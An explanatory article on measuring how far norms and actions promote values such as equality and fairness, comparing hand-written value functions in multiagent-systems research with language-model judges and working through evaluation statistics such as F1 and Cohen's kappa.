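# Language models as judges of whether states and actions promote a value

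## Values, and what it means to promote one

A normative multiagent system is a group of people, computer programs or both whose members act under shared rules, or norms. Researchers who design such systems often want to know whether a norm serves a value, meaning a broad and lasting goal such as fairness, security or autonomy by which people judge actions and outcomes. They express the answer as a number, using a value function that takes a state of the system or an action and returns a score for one value. Designers have usually written that function by hand, but a large language model can also produce the score when prompted with a description of the state or action. A model used this way is called a language-model judge. Evaluating its scores requires knowing what they measure, which is easy to get wrong.

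One way to judge whether a rule promotes equality is to calculate how it changes the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Suppose a rule taxes everyone's wealth at a flat 10% and shares the proceeds equally. After one round, the gap between any two people shrinks by 10% and average wealth stays the same, so the Gini coefficient falls by a tenth. *Phase Transitions in Economic Inequality* (2026), a simulation study of taxation, includes a "redistributive effect" index based on this before-and-after change. The sign of the index shows whether a tax raises or lowers inequality, so the index is effectively a hand-written value function for equality.

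Over many rounds the answer is less obvious. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) shows this with a toy economy in which each person's wealth grows by a random factor every round. One version also assumes that the tax discourages production, so average growth falls as the tax rate rises. The random shocks stay the same size, so they become larger relative to growth, which increases inequality. In the case dos Santos plots, where the disincentive is strong, inequality falls until the tax rate reaches about 56% and then rises, and at a high enough rate one agent ends up with all the wealth.

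This result is not a guide to tax policy, since the rate at which the effect reverses depends on how strong a disincentive the modeller assumes. But it is a clear example of a rule whose effect changes sign while its stated aim stays fixed. It also shows that "promote" needs a baseline. In the same toy economy, a 70% rate leaves wealth more equal than no tax but less equal than a 56% rate.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

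To promote a value is to make the world better with respect to it, and to demote it is to make the world worse. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) formalises this by giving each value a "value state", which is a positive whole number. An action promotes the value if it raises the number, acts against the value if it lowers the number, and does neither if the number doesn't change. The same action can promote a value in one situation and have no effect on it in another. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, use a looser test, under which behaviour is aligned with a value if its outcome "respects, upholds or promotes" it. An action that leaves a fair arrangement as fair as before could pass this test, but it would not promote fairness under the 2019 definition.

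Even then, the question has no answer until somebody defines the value for the case at hand. Osman and d'Inverno give the example of a mutual aid app. In one community, fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. A community that supports older people can't use that definition because the older members mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer, so fairness there means splitting the work evenly among the volunteers. The same week of activity could promote fairness in one community and demote it in the other.

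Expressing a value is different from promoting it. A minister can praise equality in a speech that announces a tax cut for the rich, and a schedule of tax bands can make incomes more equal without mentioning equality. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models which value a short situation expresses, separately from what the model itself prefers and whether the situation is morally acceptable. Recognising an expressed value mostly requires reading comprehension, while judging whether an action promotes a value also requires predicting its consequences. Much of the evidence on language-model judges concerns expression, so it is only indirect evidence about promotion. A model that can't tell equality from charity in a sentence is unlikely to score a policy accurately for equality, but it may still misjudge the policy even if it can make that distinction.

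The judging model may also hold the value itself, if "hold" is the right word for a stable tendency in what a model states and chooses. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) describes studying this by correlating the values that researchers elicit from a model with its ratings of how much it favours particular actions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial gaps between the values models state and the actions they choose.

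None of this disqualifies a judge, since a person who cares nothing for tradition can still see that closing a shrine demotes it. The worry is that a model's leanings may bias scores that should only describe effects. A mismatch between a model's conduct and its judgements is weak evidence of such bias. In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had models write cases that were supposed to comply with or violate a principle, then judge the same cases afresh. They audited 200 of the disagreements between the intended label and the later judgement, and traced 82% to faulty writing and 15% to the judging.

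A score for equality also doesn't settle whether the rule is right overall. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes value pluralism as the view that there are several moral values, which can conflict and can't be reduced to a single master value. On that view, two reasonable people may fully agree on how a tax affects equality and growth and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The tax in dos Santos's model slows growth, but a judge that lowers its equality score for that reason is no longer scoring only equality.

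### Schwartz's basic values

Scoring more than one value requires a list of values, and the most common choice comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten values from the biological needs of individuals, the needs of coordinated social interaction and the survival needs of groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into nineteen.

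| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal | In the nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Unchanged |
| Openness to change / self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Unchanged |
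| | Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (borders on security) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility (borders on self-transcendence) |
| | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
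| | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle. The second column of the table lists them in order, and the last value is next to the first. Neighbouring values share a motive. For instance, pursuing achievement tends to help the pursuit of power, since personal success strengthens social position. Values far apart on the circle tend to conflict: seeking novelty undermines long-standing customs, and pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping others. The four groups are the ends of two axes, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Equality belongs to universalism, and in the finer version to universalism–concern, the commitment to equality, justice and protection for all people.

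The borders between values on Schwartz's circle are drawn for convenience. He conceded in 1992 that they were arbitrary, and he and his co-authors have since compared the circle to the continuum of colours. Universalism–concern and benevolence both mean commitment to other people's welfare and differ only in whether those people are everybody or one's own group. A judge that confuses the two makes a smaller mistake than one that reads universalism as power, although both mistakes add one to a plain count of errors.

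The evidence for the structure is broad. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a questionnaire on 53,472 people and reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, recovered all 19 with 9,590 Chinese participants. But these studies concern what people find important in their own lives. Using the list to label what actions *promote* extends it beyond that purpose, and the circle, which describes which motives tend to clash, doesn't automatically apply to the effects of actions. A new pension scheme may well raise both security and self-direction, so a judge should not infer a loss on one side of the circle from a gain on the other. Osman and d'Inverno don't treat any fixed list as definitive and prefer to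 draw the values from the people a system affects.

### Detection, direction and intensity

A judgement about one value has three parts: whether the value is at stake (detection), whether the action promotes or demotes it (direction), and how strongly (intensity). *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), which introduced an early model for weighing plural values, had already separated detection from direction. Its model classified a value as relevant to a situation or not, and then as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on context. For example, if the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes it, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant.

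Here is a scene to label by hand, on a scale from −2 (strongly demotes) to +2 (strongly promotes). *Thirty farmers vote to pool a tenth of each year's harvest and divide the pool equally. At the meeting one of them says that land has always fed the family that works it.*

Universalism–concern and self-direction–action are both at stake. The vote promotes the first modestly, since the pool evens out a tenth of the differences, so +1 seems fair. It demotes the second a little because each farmer loses the free use of part of the crop, so the label is −1. Stimulation is not at stake and gets no direction. The farmer's remark expresses tradition, but the vote breaks with the custom he describes, so tradition is labeled −1. A judge that confused expressing a value with promoting it would give tradition a positive label.

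Security–personal is harder to score. The pool helps a family through a bad year, which one careful reader might score +2 and another might not notice. A score of 0 would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that the value is not at stake or that gains and losses cancel out. Researchers who ask only for a single number can't tell these two cases apart.

### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with reference labels, which come from people or from an agreed procedure. Suppose we have yes-or-no labels from a judge and from people for the question "does this scene promote the value?", covering 100 scenes and two values. The counts below are invented.

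| Value | Both yes | Only judge yes | Only reference yes | Both no | Precision | Recall | F1 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36 | 4 | 4 | 56 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Universalism | 4 | 4 | 6 | 86 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 90% | 0.39 |

Precision is the share of the judge's yes answers that are correct, which for universalism is 4 out of 8. Recall is the share of true cases that the judge identifies, here 4 out of 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low.

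There are two ways to compute a single F1 for the whole judge, and they can give different results. Micro F1 pools the counts for both values first and comes to 0.82, because security supplies most of the positive cases. Macro F1 averages the two F1 scores, so equality, the rarer value, counts as much as security, and the result is 0.67. The micro figure greatly overstates how well the judge does on equality.

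Raw agreement flatters it even more. A judge that answered "no" to every universalism scene would also agree with the reference 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own share of yeses but assigned them at random. For universalism, the judge gives 8 yeses and the reference 10, so by chance both would answer yes in 0.8% of scenes and no in 82.8%, for a total of 83.6%. The observed agreement of 90% is not far above that, and kappa is 0.39. The judge that always answers no has a kappa of exactly 0.

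Unweighted kappa can also measure agreement on direction, with "promotes", "demotes" and "neither" as the labels, but it treats confusing "promotes" with "demotes" as no worse than confusing either one with "neither". Measuring agreement on intensity requires a correlation or an average error instead.

A kappa of 1 is the wrong target for a judge if careful people don't reach it with each other, so the natural standard is the kappa between two people. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, two people independently chose one of the ten Schwartz values for each of 1,000 short Russian texts, after an introduction to the theory and with a guide at hand. They picked the same value 62.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.582. A judge that agreed with a person at that level would be doing as well as a second person, and its remaining disagreements would reflect the difficulty of the task as much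 as the judge's errors. Without that comparison, we couldn't tell whether a kappa of 0.55 was a poor result on an easy task or about as good as anyone can expect on a hard one.

Single annotators in the same study agreed with the reference label 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.756), more often than they agreed with each other. A judge tested against the reference labels should be compared with this higher figure. Those labels came from two language models that had already agreed on each text, so the kappa measures how far people endorse the models' choice when the models agree.

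Some disagreement between people isn't error. Members of the two mutual-aid communities would label the same week differently for fairness, and each label would be correct by that community's definition. The standard for a judge that serves one of those communities is how well two members of that community agree with each other.

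## Measuring alignment with hand-written value functions

A norm affects many actions over a long period, so a score for one state or action is only a starting point for judging the norm. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for combining such scores into a single number for the norm, called the degree of alignment. The formula takes a value function as its input.

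### From states to a degree of alignment

The model consists of states, actions and transitions. A transition leads from one state to the next through an action, and a path is a chain of transitions. Sierra and colleagues explain norms with the example of a payday. Without taxes, receiving a salary takes a person from a state with x in savings to a state with x plus the salary. Under a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a state with x plus 80% of the salary. A norm is therefore a change to the possible transitions, including where they lead.

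The model represents a value with a function, Prf(s, s′), that returns a number from −1 to 1 for how much a given person prefers state s′ to state s with respect to that value. A positive number means that moving from s to s′ promotes the value. Someone who cares about equality between men and women might base the number on equal pay and equal parental leave, and ignore whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Sierra and colleagues left a general method for writing such functions to future work.

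The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average preference over all transitions on all paths that are possible under the norm:

Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σ_d Prf(s, s′) / Σₚ length(p)

Here p runs over the paths, d runs over the transitions in each path, and s and s′ are the states before and after the transition.

Suppose two neighbours own 10 and 5 sacks of grain, and events under some norm can take only two courses. We can measure inequality as the gap between their holdings divided by the larger holding, which is 0.5 at the start. One of the functions that Sierra and colleagues use defines the preference for equality as the fall in this figure.

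| Path | Holdings | Preference at each transition | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 5) → (10, 7) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | (10, 5) → (10, 4) → (10, 3) → (10, 2) | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The four preferences sum to −0.1, so the degree of alignment is −0.1 / 4 = −0.025, and the norm is slightly misaligned with equality. But averaging within each path first and then across the two paths gives +0.05, which would make the norm slightly aligned. The results differ because the formula divides by the total number of transitions, so path B counts three times as much as path A. Sierra and colleagues say their formula gives equal weight to all paths and all transitions, but it can do both only if the paths are equally long. Their practical version meets this condition because it samples x random paths of a fixed length l and divides by x × l.

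The formula doesn't compare the world under the norm with the world without it, so a norm that changed nothing would still get a positive score for equality if wealth was evening out anyway. Sierra and colleagues also define relative alignment, which is one norm's degree of alignment minus another's. Using "no norm" as the second norm isolates the first norm's effect. They treat all transitions as equally likely, but concede that real decisions usually aren't.

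Each preference belongs to one person, so judging a change for a group and across several values requires combining scores further, and the order can affect the result. Suppose a change scores +1 for security and −1 for privacy in one person's view, and the reverse in another's. If we average each person's two scores and then take the lower result, we get 0. If we take the lower score for each value and then average, we get −1. Sierra and colleagues point out that using plain averages at both steps avoids the problem.

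### Four functions called equality

Sierra and colleagues tested the model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a fixed tax of a third of all gains, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9 but does not tax smaller gains.

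They then wrote four preference functions that a player might adopt under the name of equality. One is the gap function from the grain example. Another, at the opposite extreme, rewards the player's own gains regardless of the gap, and the other two combine both concerns. The researchers sampled 20,000 runs of ten games each, with players choosing at random among their available moves.

When the first player always cooperates and the second picks either move, the gap function ranks the incremental tax first and the fixed tax level with no tax. Those two tie because the fixed tax takes a third from both players, which leaves the ratio of their holdings unchanged. The own-gain function ranks no tax first and the incremental tax last, so the order of the norms depends on which function the designer calls "equality".

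Under the gap function, each preference is the gap before a transition minus the gap after it, so the intermediate gaps cancel along a path and the sum is the first gap minus the last. On path B this is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. With functions of this kind, the average over transitions depends only on where a path starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. A society that becomes equal after years of extreme inequality therefore gets the same score as one that moves there steadily, provided they start from the same gap and take the same number of steps.

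### The tax model

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, scored the final state directly and for society as a whole, from the viewpoint of a tax authority, instead of combining individual preferences. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, developed the method further using the same example.

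Their simulated society has 200 members, who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them try to evade taxes. In each round, the rules collect a share of everyone's wealth that depends on which fifth of the wealth ranking they belong to. The authorities catch each evader with some probability and charge a fine on top of the tax. They then invest the money, which grows by 5%, and pay it back in shares that also depend on wealth group. The two value functions are:

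equality = 1 − 2 × Gini coefficient

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth) − 1

The equality and fairness scores both run from −1 to 1. The degree of alignment is the expected score at the end of a path, which Montes and Sierra estimated from 500 simulated paths of ten rounds each. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, to search for the best tax rates, payouts, detection probability and fine. The best rules for equality scored 0.95, which corresponds to a Gini coefficient of about 0.025. The best rules for fairness scored 0.93, meaning that on average over 96% of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth.

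A score of zero doesn't mean "no effect", because the society doesn't start at zero. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini coefficient of about a third, so the equality score is about +0.33 before any rule applies. About a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth by chance, so the fairness score starts at about −0.6. Montes and Sierra concluded that equality and fairness were very incompatible under the best rules for equality, which scored −0.28 on fairness. That is still well above −0.6, so if promoting a value means raising it from where it was, these rules promoted fairness, although they left it at a low level.

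The scale also depends on whether we evaluate final states or transitions. If we use the fall in the Gini coefficient as the preference and average it over ten transitions, the society that scored 0.95 for equality gets only about 0.03 for the same redistribution. We therefore can't meaningfully compare degrees of alignment across studies without checking what each study averages.

The fairness function measures less than its name suggests, because it only considers where the evaders end up. The rules that maximise it take 72% and 66% from the two richest groups in every round, pay 42% of the fund to the middle group and give the poorest group 2%. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest taxpayers are stuck there too. Montes and Sierra note that these rules also impoverish law-abiding citizens.

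The function also scores an evader just above the poorest fifth the same as an evader who is the richest person in the society. Under the best rules for equality, some evaders became much richer than the average honest taxpayer. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that this conflicts with the ordinary sense of a fair tax code, which their function doesn't explicitly capture.

### Scoring the norm without a simulation

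Simulating a society requires a model of how it works, which designers often lack. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, instead score the action that a norm regulates. For each value, the designer supplies one number for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and another for how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both between −1 and 1. The two numbers can't both be positive or both be negative. A promotion function then turns them into a score for the norm:

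- An obligation scores (perform − skip) / 2.
- A prohibition scores the negative of that.
- A permission scores a fixed fraction of what the obligation would score, with the fraction chosen by the designer.

In one example, people in a game find garbage in the way as they walk to a destination. Cleaning it up scores 0.8 for civility and skipping it scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. Cleaning takes time, so it scores −0.5 for timeliness and skipping it scores +0.5, which gives the obligation −0.5. The designer ranks civility above timeliness and gives it twice the weight, so the obligation's total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all visible garbage gets 0, and permission to kick garbage aside gets −1, so the method selects the first norm. With equal weights, the totals would be −0.1, −0.5 and 0, and the method would select permission to kick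 garbage aside.

Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to survey data from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, with religion and permissiveness as the values and adoption by same-sex couples and divorce as the actions. They scored adoption using a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The answers of people who called religion important gave the score for religion, and everyone else's answers gave the score for permissiveness. They weighted each value by the share of respondents in its group. The method recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

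They presented this as an illustration, but it shows how easily a value function can measure something other than the value. Religious Swedes mostly agreed with the statement, so adoption by same-sex couples gets a score of +0.44 for religion in Sweden. That score measures whether religious people approve of such adoption, not whether it makes a society more religious. And since the weights are the sizes of the two groups, the final score is close to the average answer of all respondents, so an opinion poll that ignored values would have given Sweden roughly the same 0.56 for permitting adoption.

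Direct scoring takes little effort and works for values that nobody knows how to simulate, but the designer has to know an action's effects in advance. In dos Santos's toy economy, a redistributive tax lowers inequality up to a certain rate and raises it above that rate. A designer who gave "redistribute wealth" a fixed positive score for equality would miss this reversal. A simulation scored with the Gini coefficient would reveal it if the model included the tax's disincentive effect.

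### Grounding an abstract value in measurable properties

All these functions require someone to turn a word such as "fairness" into something measurable. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) does this with a value taxonomy, a diagram with the abstract value at the top, more specific concepts below it and measurable properties at the bottom. Each entry can have an importance between −1 and 1. In the paper's worked version, an entry's importance is the average of the importances of the entries directly below it. The same diagram can be used in a new context with different importances, so that some branches no longer count.

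Osman and d'Inverno's main example is again uHelp, the mutual-aid app. The rule against asking for more help than one gives came from its first users, a community of single mothers who wanted to discourage greedy members. The app could measure giving by how often a member offers help or by how often somebody accepts the offer. Osman and d'Inverno warn that if only accepted offers counted, members who volunteer but never get picked would lose the right to ask for help, a problem that counting all offers solves.

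In the community supporting older people, fairness means a balanced workload among the volunteers. The property compares the actual distribution of tasks with a perfectly even one and requires the difference to stay below a threshold. In the running example, the single mothers like this idea and add it to their own definition. A third branch, fair reward, has no measurable property yet, so it can't contribute to any score.

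To calculate alignment, Osman and d'Inverno multiply how well the community satisfies each property by the property's importance, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. Suppose balanced give-and-take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and balanced workload has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Even a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, because the sum is divided by the number of properties and not by their total importance.

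### What hand-writing buys and where it fails

The biggest advantage of a hand-written function is that anyone can check it. For example, the published formula for balanced give-and-take requires a member's requests divided by their offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with the ratio. A member who asks ten times and offers once would therefore count as very fair, which is the opposite of what the mothers wanted. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the 0.475, because Osman and d'Inverno assumed the satisfaction figures. But an app that optimised the formula as printed would reward freeloading. A reader can find the mistake in one line and fix it by inverting the ratio.

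Hand-written functions also give the same state the same score every time, so any difference between two simulations of the tax model comes from the rules or from chance events in the society. This matters for a search that evaluates many candidate rules on 500 paths each. Montes and Sierra published their code, so others can rerun the whole calculation.

A fixed function also makes it possible to prove things about the results. Montes and Sierra used the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, to measure how much each norm contributes to alignment. A norm's Shapley value is a weighted average of the changes in alignment when that norm is added to each possible combination of the others. They proved that the contributions add up to the gain in alignment over a society in which nothing changes. In the tax model, the contributions sum to 0.61 for equality and 1.52 for fairness, which matches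 the rise from the starting scores of about 0.33 and −0.6. Tax collection accounts for 0.50 of the 0.61 gain in equality, while the fine accounts for only 0.01.

None of this guarantees that the function measures the right thing. Montes and Sierra say that their functions won't generally apply to other systems, because each one depends on the variables that describe a particular system. Even a small change to the same system can make a function unsuitable. If the tax model had more than 40 evaders, they couldn't all fit in the poorest fifth, so the fairness score could never reach 1. The designer would have to notice this and rewrite the function.

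Open-ended states are a more serious obstacle. The tax model describes each person by their wealth and wealth group, so a Gini coefficient is easy to calculate. A conversation, a village meeting or a social media post has no such variables. Tradition also has no obvious equivalent of the Gini coefficient. A designer could count how often people attend a ceremony, but would need separate measures for inherited crafts and family customs, and would still miss anything nobody thought to list. A language-model judge is appealing mainly because it can take a description in ordinary words as input.

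The designer's own views also shape the result. Montes and Sierra deliberately give the designer "complete control on the meaning of values". Osman and d'Inverno want the people affected to agree on the concepts, but leave engineers to define the properties. The choice between offers and accepted offers shows how much can depend on those definitions. Designers who use established measures still have to choose among them. The Gini coefficient responds to changes anywhere in the income distribution, whereas the Palma ratio compares the richest tenth with the poorest 40%. A policy that only evens out incomes within the middle 50% therefore improves the Gini coefficient but leaves the Palma ratio unchanged. Publishing the formula lets others object to the choice.

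### Learning the function from people

Designers can also learn a value function from people's judgements or behaviour without using a language model. One approach, mentioned by Serramia and colleagues, is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers from people's choices which goals would make those choices sensible. People don't have to define their values, but the algorithm can infer the wrong ones. For example, a doctor who skips a long conversation with a patient may care about autonomy but be short of time. Osman and d'Inverno warn that learning values from interactions is prone to error, while asking people to spell them out takes a lot of effort.

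Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, describes an ongoing study with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that asks doctors to judge specific cases against four values from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The researchers are compiling patient cases, each of which lists the patient's state according to a set of criteria, an action, and how the state changed afterwards. Doctors will mark whether the action promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each value. An evolutionary algorithm will then search for the formulas that best fit their answers.

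The plan avoids some of the problems with writing value functions by hand. Doctors only have to recognise when an action promotes autonomy, not invent a formula for it. The labels also concern the effects of actions, unlike the survey answers in the European example. The result is still a formula, so people can read it, challenge it and run it repeatedly. The team intends to use the learned formulas to give medical staff feedback on possible actions and to assess whole treatment protocols.

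But the formula can only use the criteria in the case file. If the file doesn't record whether the patient understood the options, the score for autonomy can't account for it. A hospital with different records, or a different profession, would probably need a new study. The doctors may also disagree about what justice requires, and a single formula fitted to all their answers would hide that disagreement.

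The labels also don't determine intensity, since they only give direction. Suppose a learned formula scores three transitions at +0.5, −0.3 and −0.3, for an average of about −0.03. Cubing the scores keeps every sign the same, so the new formula fits the doctors' answers equally well. But the average becomes about +0.02, which changes the protocol from slightly misaligned to slightly aligned. To decide between the formulas, the researchers would have to ask the doctors how strongly each action promotes or demotes a value, or at least which of two actions does so more.

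## How a language-model judge is built

To use a language model as the value function in the alignment formula, a designer has to describe the state or action in words and then convert the model's answer into a score between −1 and 1.

Describing the state is easy when it is text, such as a conversation or a social media post. It's harder for a system like Montes and Sierra's tax model, where the state is a list of 200 people's wealth. The designer could paste in all 200 figures or summarise them, for instance by writing that the richest fifth owns more than a third of the wealth. Summarising them means choosing what matters for equality, and a summary that included the Gini coefficient would leave the judge almost nothing to assess. Published designs mostly start from a given description and differ in how they turn it into a score.

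### Seven labels from a theory of values

In *Value Lens* (2025), de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski use three language models. The first reads academic papers on a theory of values and writes a specification, a structured file with each value's name, description, group, tags and examples. Experts correct the file and add more tags and examples. The second, a detection model, receives the specification and a text and lists the values that the text refers to, explicitly or implicitly. The third, a grading model, gives each listed value one of seven labels and a short justification.

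| Label | Symbol | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | + + + | The text defends the value with urgency and makes it central |
| Mild support | + | The text mentions the value favourably but doesn't dwell on it |
| Neutral | o | The text mentions the value without taking a side |
| Mild resistance | – | The text questions the value or plays it down |
| Strong resistance | – – – | The text attacks the value directly or keeps rejecting it |
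| Reframing | ± | The text acknowledges the value but shifts its meaning, without open support or opposition |
| No values | ∅ | The text is factual or technical and evaluates nothing |

In the tests, all queries went to Llama 4 Scout, so the three models were one model with three prompts. The grading model works from the detected values, so it cannot restore one that the detection model missed.

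The symbols in the table come from the system's successor, which de la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski (2026) present in *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text*. The successor keeps the same sequence but makes the expert review optional. A coordinating program monitors the collection of source papers and triggers a rewrite of the specification whenever the collection changes, which makes it easy to replace Schwartz's theory with another. But a designer comparing norms should keep the specification fixed, since a new version is in effect a new value function.

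De la Cruz and colleagues illustrate the process with a short text by someone who used to want to climb the corporate ladder. The writer now cares more about personal fulfilment than about titles or pay, and thinks of success as balance and happiness. For achievement, the specification lists tags such as success, ambition, status and prestige, and examples such as getting a promotion. For self-direction, it lists tags such as independence, freedom and creativity, and examples such as choosing one's own career path.

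The detection model lists achievement, based on the writer's former goal, and self-direction, based on the remarks about fulfilment, balance and happiness. The grading model labels achievement "mild resistance" because the text presents career success as a goal the writer has left behind. It labels self-direction "strong support" because the writer puts personal growth and autonomy above external success.

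This reading is plausible, but a careful person could disagree with much of it. Schwartz places status under power, so the specification already departs from his categories, and the remark about titles and pay could count against power, a value the detection model doesn't list. Happiness is arguably closer to hedonism than to self-direction. The definition of strong support requires emotional, moral and logical urgency, and this text is calm. The writer redefines success more than rejects it, so "reframing" would suit achievement at least as well as "mild resistance".

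### Tone and effect

A bigger problem for measuring alignment is that the corporate-ladder text describes a change of mind but no effect on the world. The grading prompt suits such texts because De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues tell the model to base its label on evidence such as rhetorical emphasis, emotional tone, framing, repetition and placement. They also ask the model how far the text "promotes or demotes" each value, but a label based on this evidence measures how the text expresses the value.

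By the definitions in the table, a purely factual record of the farmers' vote to pool part of their harvest should get "no values" because it contains no evaluation, even though the vote makes their holdings more equal. A passionate speech for equality at the same meeting should get "strong support", even if the farmers then reject the pool.

To apply their system to actions, de la Cruz and colleagues propose writing out each action's objectives and implications and analysing that description. They want to replace fixed lists of which action promotes which value, because those lists fail when the context changes. For the farmers, the description might include the pool's objective of protecting families from bad harvests, and the implication that families with a good year will give up more grain than they get back. A judge can infer from this that the pool evens out differences between families.

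The proposal helps, but whoever writes the description now has to predict the consequences, as designers do when they score actions directly. If the description wrongly says that a tax will reduce inequality, the judge will probably repeat the mistake. Including the objectives is also risky, because the judge could still read a norm that aims at equality and fails as support for it. A designer who only cares about promotion could leave the objectives out. The wording still matters, because a model that follows the grading instructions should give "a just and overdue sharing of the harvest" a stronger label than a plain account of the same pool.

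The alignment formula also requires a number for each label, and the spacing between the numbers affects the result, as it does for the formulas learned from doctors. One "strong support" and two "mild resistance" labels average 0 if mild counts half as much as strong, but about 0.11 if it counts a third as much, as the symbols suggest. "No values" can reasonably be 0, but "reframing" doesn't fit anywhere on a scale from resistance to support. De la Cruz and colleagues leave it to future work to check the intensity scale against human judgement.

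### Judging a recommendation

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, built a judge that gets closer to actions. They wanted to know whether the advice a model gives matches the values it states, so they needed to score pieces of advice. Their ValueJudge uses GPT-4.1-mini to list which of Schwartz's ten values are present. GPT-4.1 then gives each listed value one of three scores:

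- +1 if the advice favours acting on the value
- −1 if it favours acting against the value
- 0 if it discusses the value without committing to a direction.

Only the final recommendation counts towards the score. For example, one sample text in the prompt gets 0 for conformity because it only lists confronting someone, involving the landlord and trying mediation as options that could help. Advice to put safety first, even if that means less freedom, gets +1 for security. It would get the same score even if following it made the person less safe, because ValueJudge measures what the advice favours, not its results.

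The detection prompt is strict. A value counts as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, and the model should include a value only if it is at least 80% certain that the value is a main driver of the advice. Rakshit and colleagues also tightened the definitions after comparing the judge's labels with those of human annotators. Hedonism, for instance, doesn't cover comfort or stress relief unless enjoyment is the main goal.

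Strict detection avoids vague labels, but it would be a poor fit for evaluating norms. It counts only the values that drove a decision, so it would miss any that nobody considered, and a norm's accidental harm is often the main reason to evaluate it. A judge of norms would need to list every value that the norm affects, including those that its designers overlooked.

ValueJudge's scores can be used directly in the alignment formula, although a small improvement counts as much as a large one. The designer only has to decide how to treat values the judge doesn't detect. Rakshit and colleagues give these a separate symbol. They keep the symbol when they track whether a value in a model's reasoning disappears from its final advice, but count it as 0 when they compare advice with stated values.

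The alignment formula requires counting an undetected value as 0, because it divides by the total number of transitions. Suppose fairness is at stake in two of ten transitions and improves both times. Counting the other eight as 0 gives an average of 0.2, while leaving them out gives 1. The separate symbol is still worth storing, since a long run of undetected values may mean that the descriptions leave out relevant facts.

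### Judges trained for the task

Researchers can also train a smaller model to judge values instead of prompting a general one. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) used GPT-4 to list the relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations and to label whether each one supports the action, opposes it or could do either depending on context. It then used the results to train models of several sizes, the main one with three billion parameters.

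The trained model assigns a probability to each possible label, so a designer can use a number such as 0.8 in place of the word "supports". To judge an action overall, the researchers multiply each value's relevance by its valence (how far the value supports or opposes the action) and add up the products. To score an action on a single value, the designer could use that value's product alone.

A probability measures how certain the label is, not the size of the effect. Giving a stranger a coin helps them a little and almost certainly does no harm, so "supports" should have a probability close to 1. A land reform might greatly reduce inequality or might backfire, so its probabilities could be spread over all three labels. The alignment formula would then give the coin more weight than the reform.

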